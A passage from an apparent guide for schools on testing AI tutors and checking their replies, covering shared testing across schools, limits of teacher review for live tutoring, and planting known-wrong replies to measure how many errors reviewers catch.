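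Small schools need to share the work of finding rarer failures. If twenty schools each mark 150 conversations, they have 3,000 between them, and the marking takes one person at each school seven or eight hours. The results can be combined only if all the schools use the same product with the same settings. The group whose ten schools had unknowingly bought similar products could have run one test for all of them. Suppliers and government could test for the dangerous and very rare failures, since a computer can run thousands of scripted conversations and pass only the suspicious replies to a person.

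A small school can also choose a use that is easier to check. If the tutor works only from a sheet of 20 sums, a teacher can enter the three most common mistakes for each sum and read all 60 replies before the class sees the sheet. She can limit the tutor to lessons, where she will notice a confused or upset pupil, until another school has tested it for homework.

### Whether to read every reply

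Suppliers often answer worries about errors by promising "a human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises the AI. The Los Angeles school district said Ed's chatbot would return once it had a human in the loop again, but the phrase doesn't specify how many replies anyone would read, or when.

Teacher review can be a safeguard for written feedback on essays, because the teacher can correct a comment before the pupil sees it. Reviewing 30 comments at two minutes each takes an hour. Live tutoring is much harder to review. If 30 pupils each receive one reply a minute and a teacher needs ten seconds to check a reply, she can keep up with only six pupils. When pupils use the assistant at home in the evening, there is usually nobody to check its replies.

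Even a reviewer with enough time may approve too much. In the LearnLM trial, tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts unchanged. That rate is equally consistent with careful tutors reviewing good drafts and with tired tutors who had stopped reading. The second possibility is a concern because trained tutors judging whether praise was effective made more mistakes after seeing a wrong AI verdict than without one.

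A school can test how well a reviewer catches a tutor's errors by mixing 20 replies with known mistakes in with the genuine ones and counting how many she finds. Software stops the planted replies from reaching pupils. If she catches 12, review stops roughly 60% of errors of that kind, so a tutor that gets 5% of its replies wrong will still give pupils a wrong reply about 2% of the time. If she catches only two, review gives pupils little protection. She may need fewer replies to check, or a screen that shows the pupil's work first and the tutor's verdict only after she has made her own.
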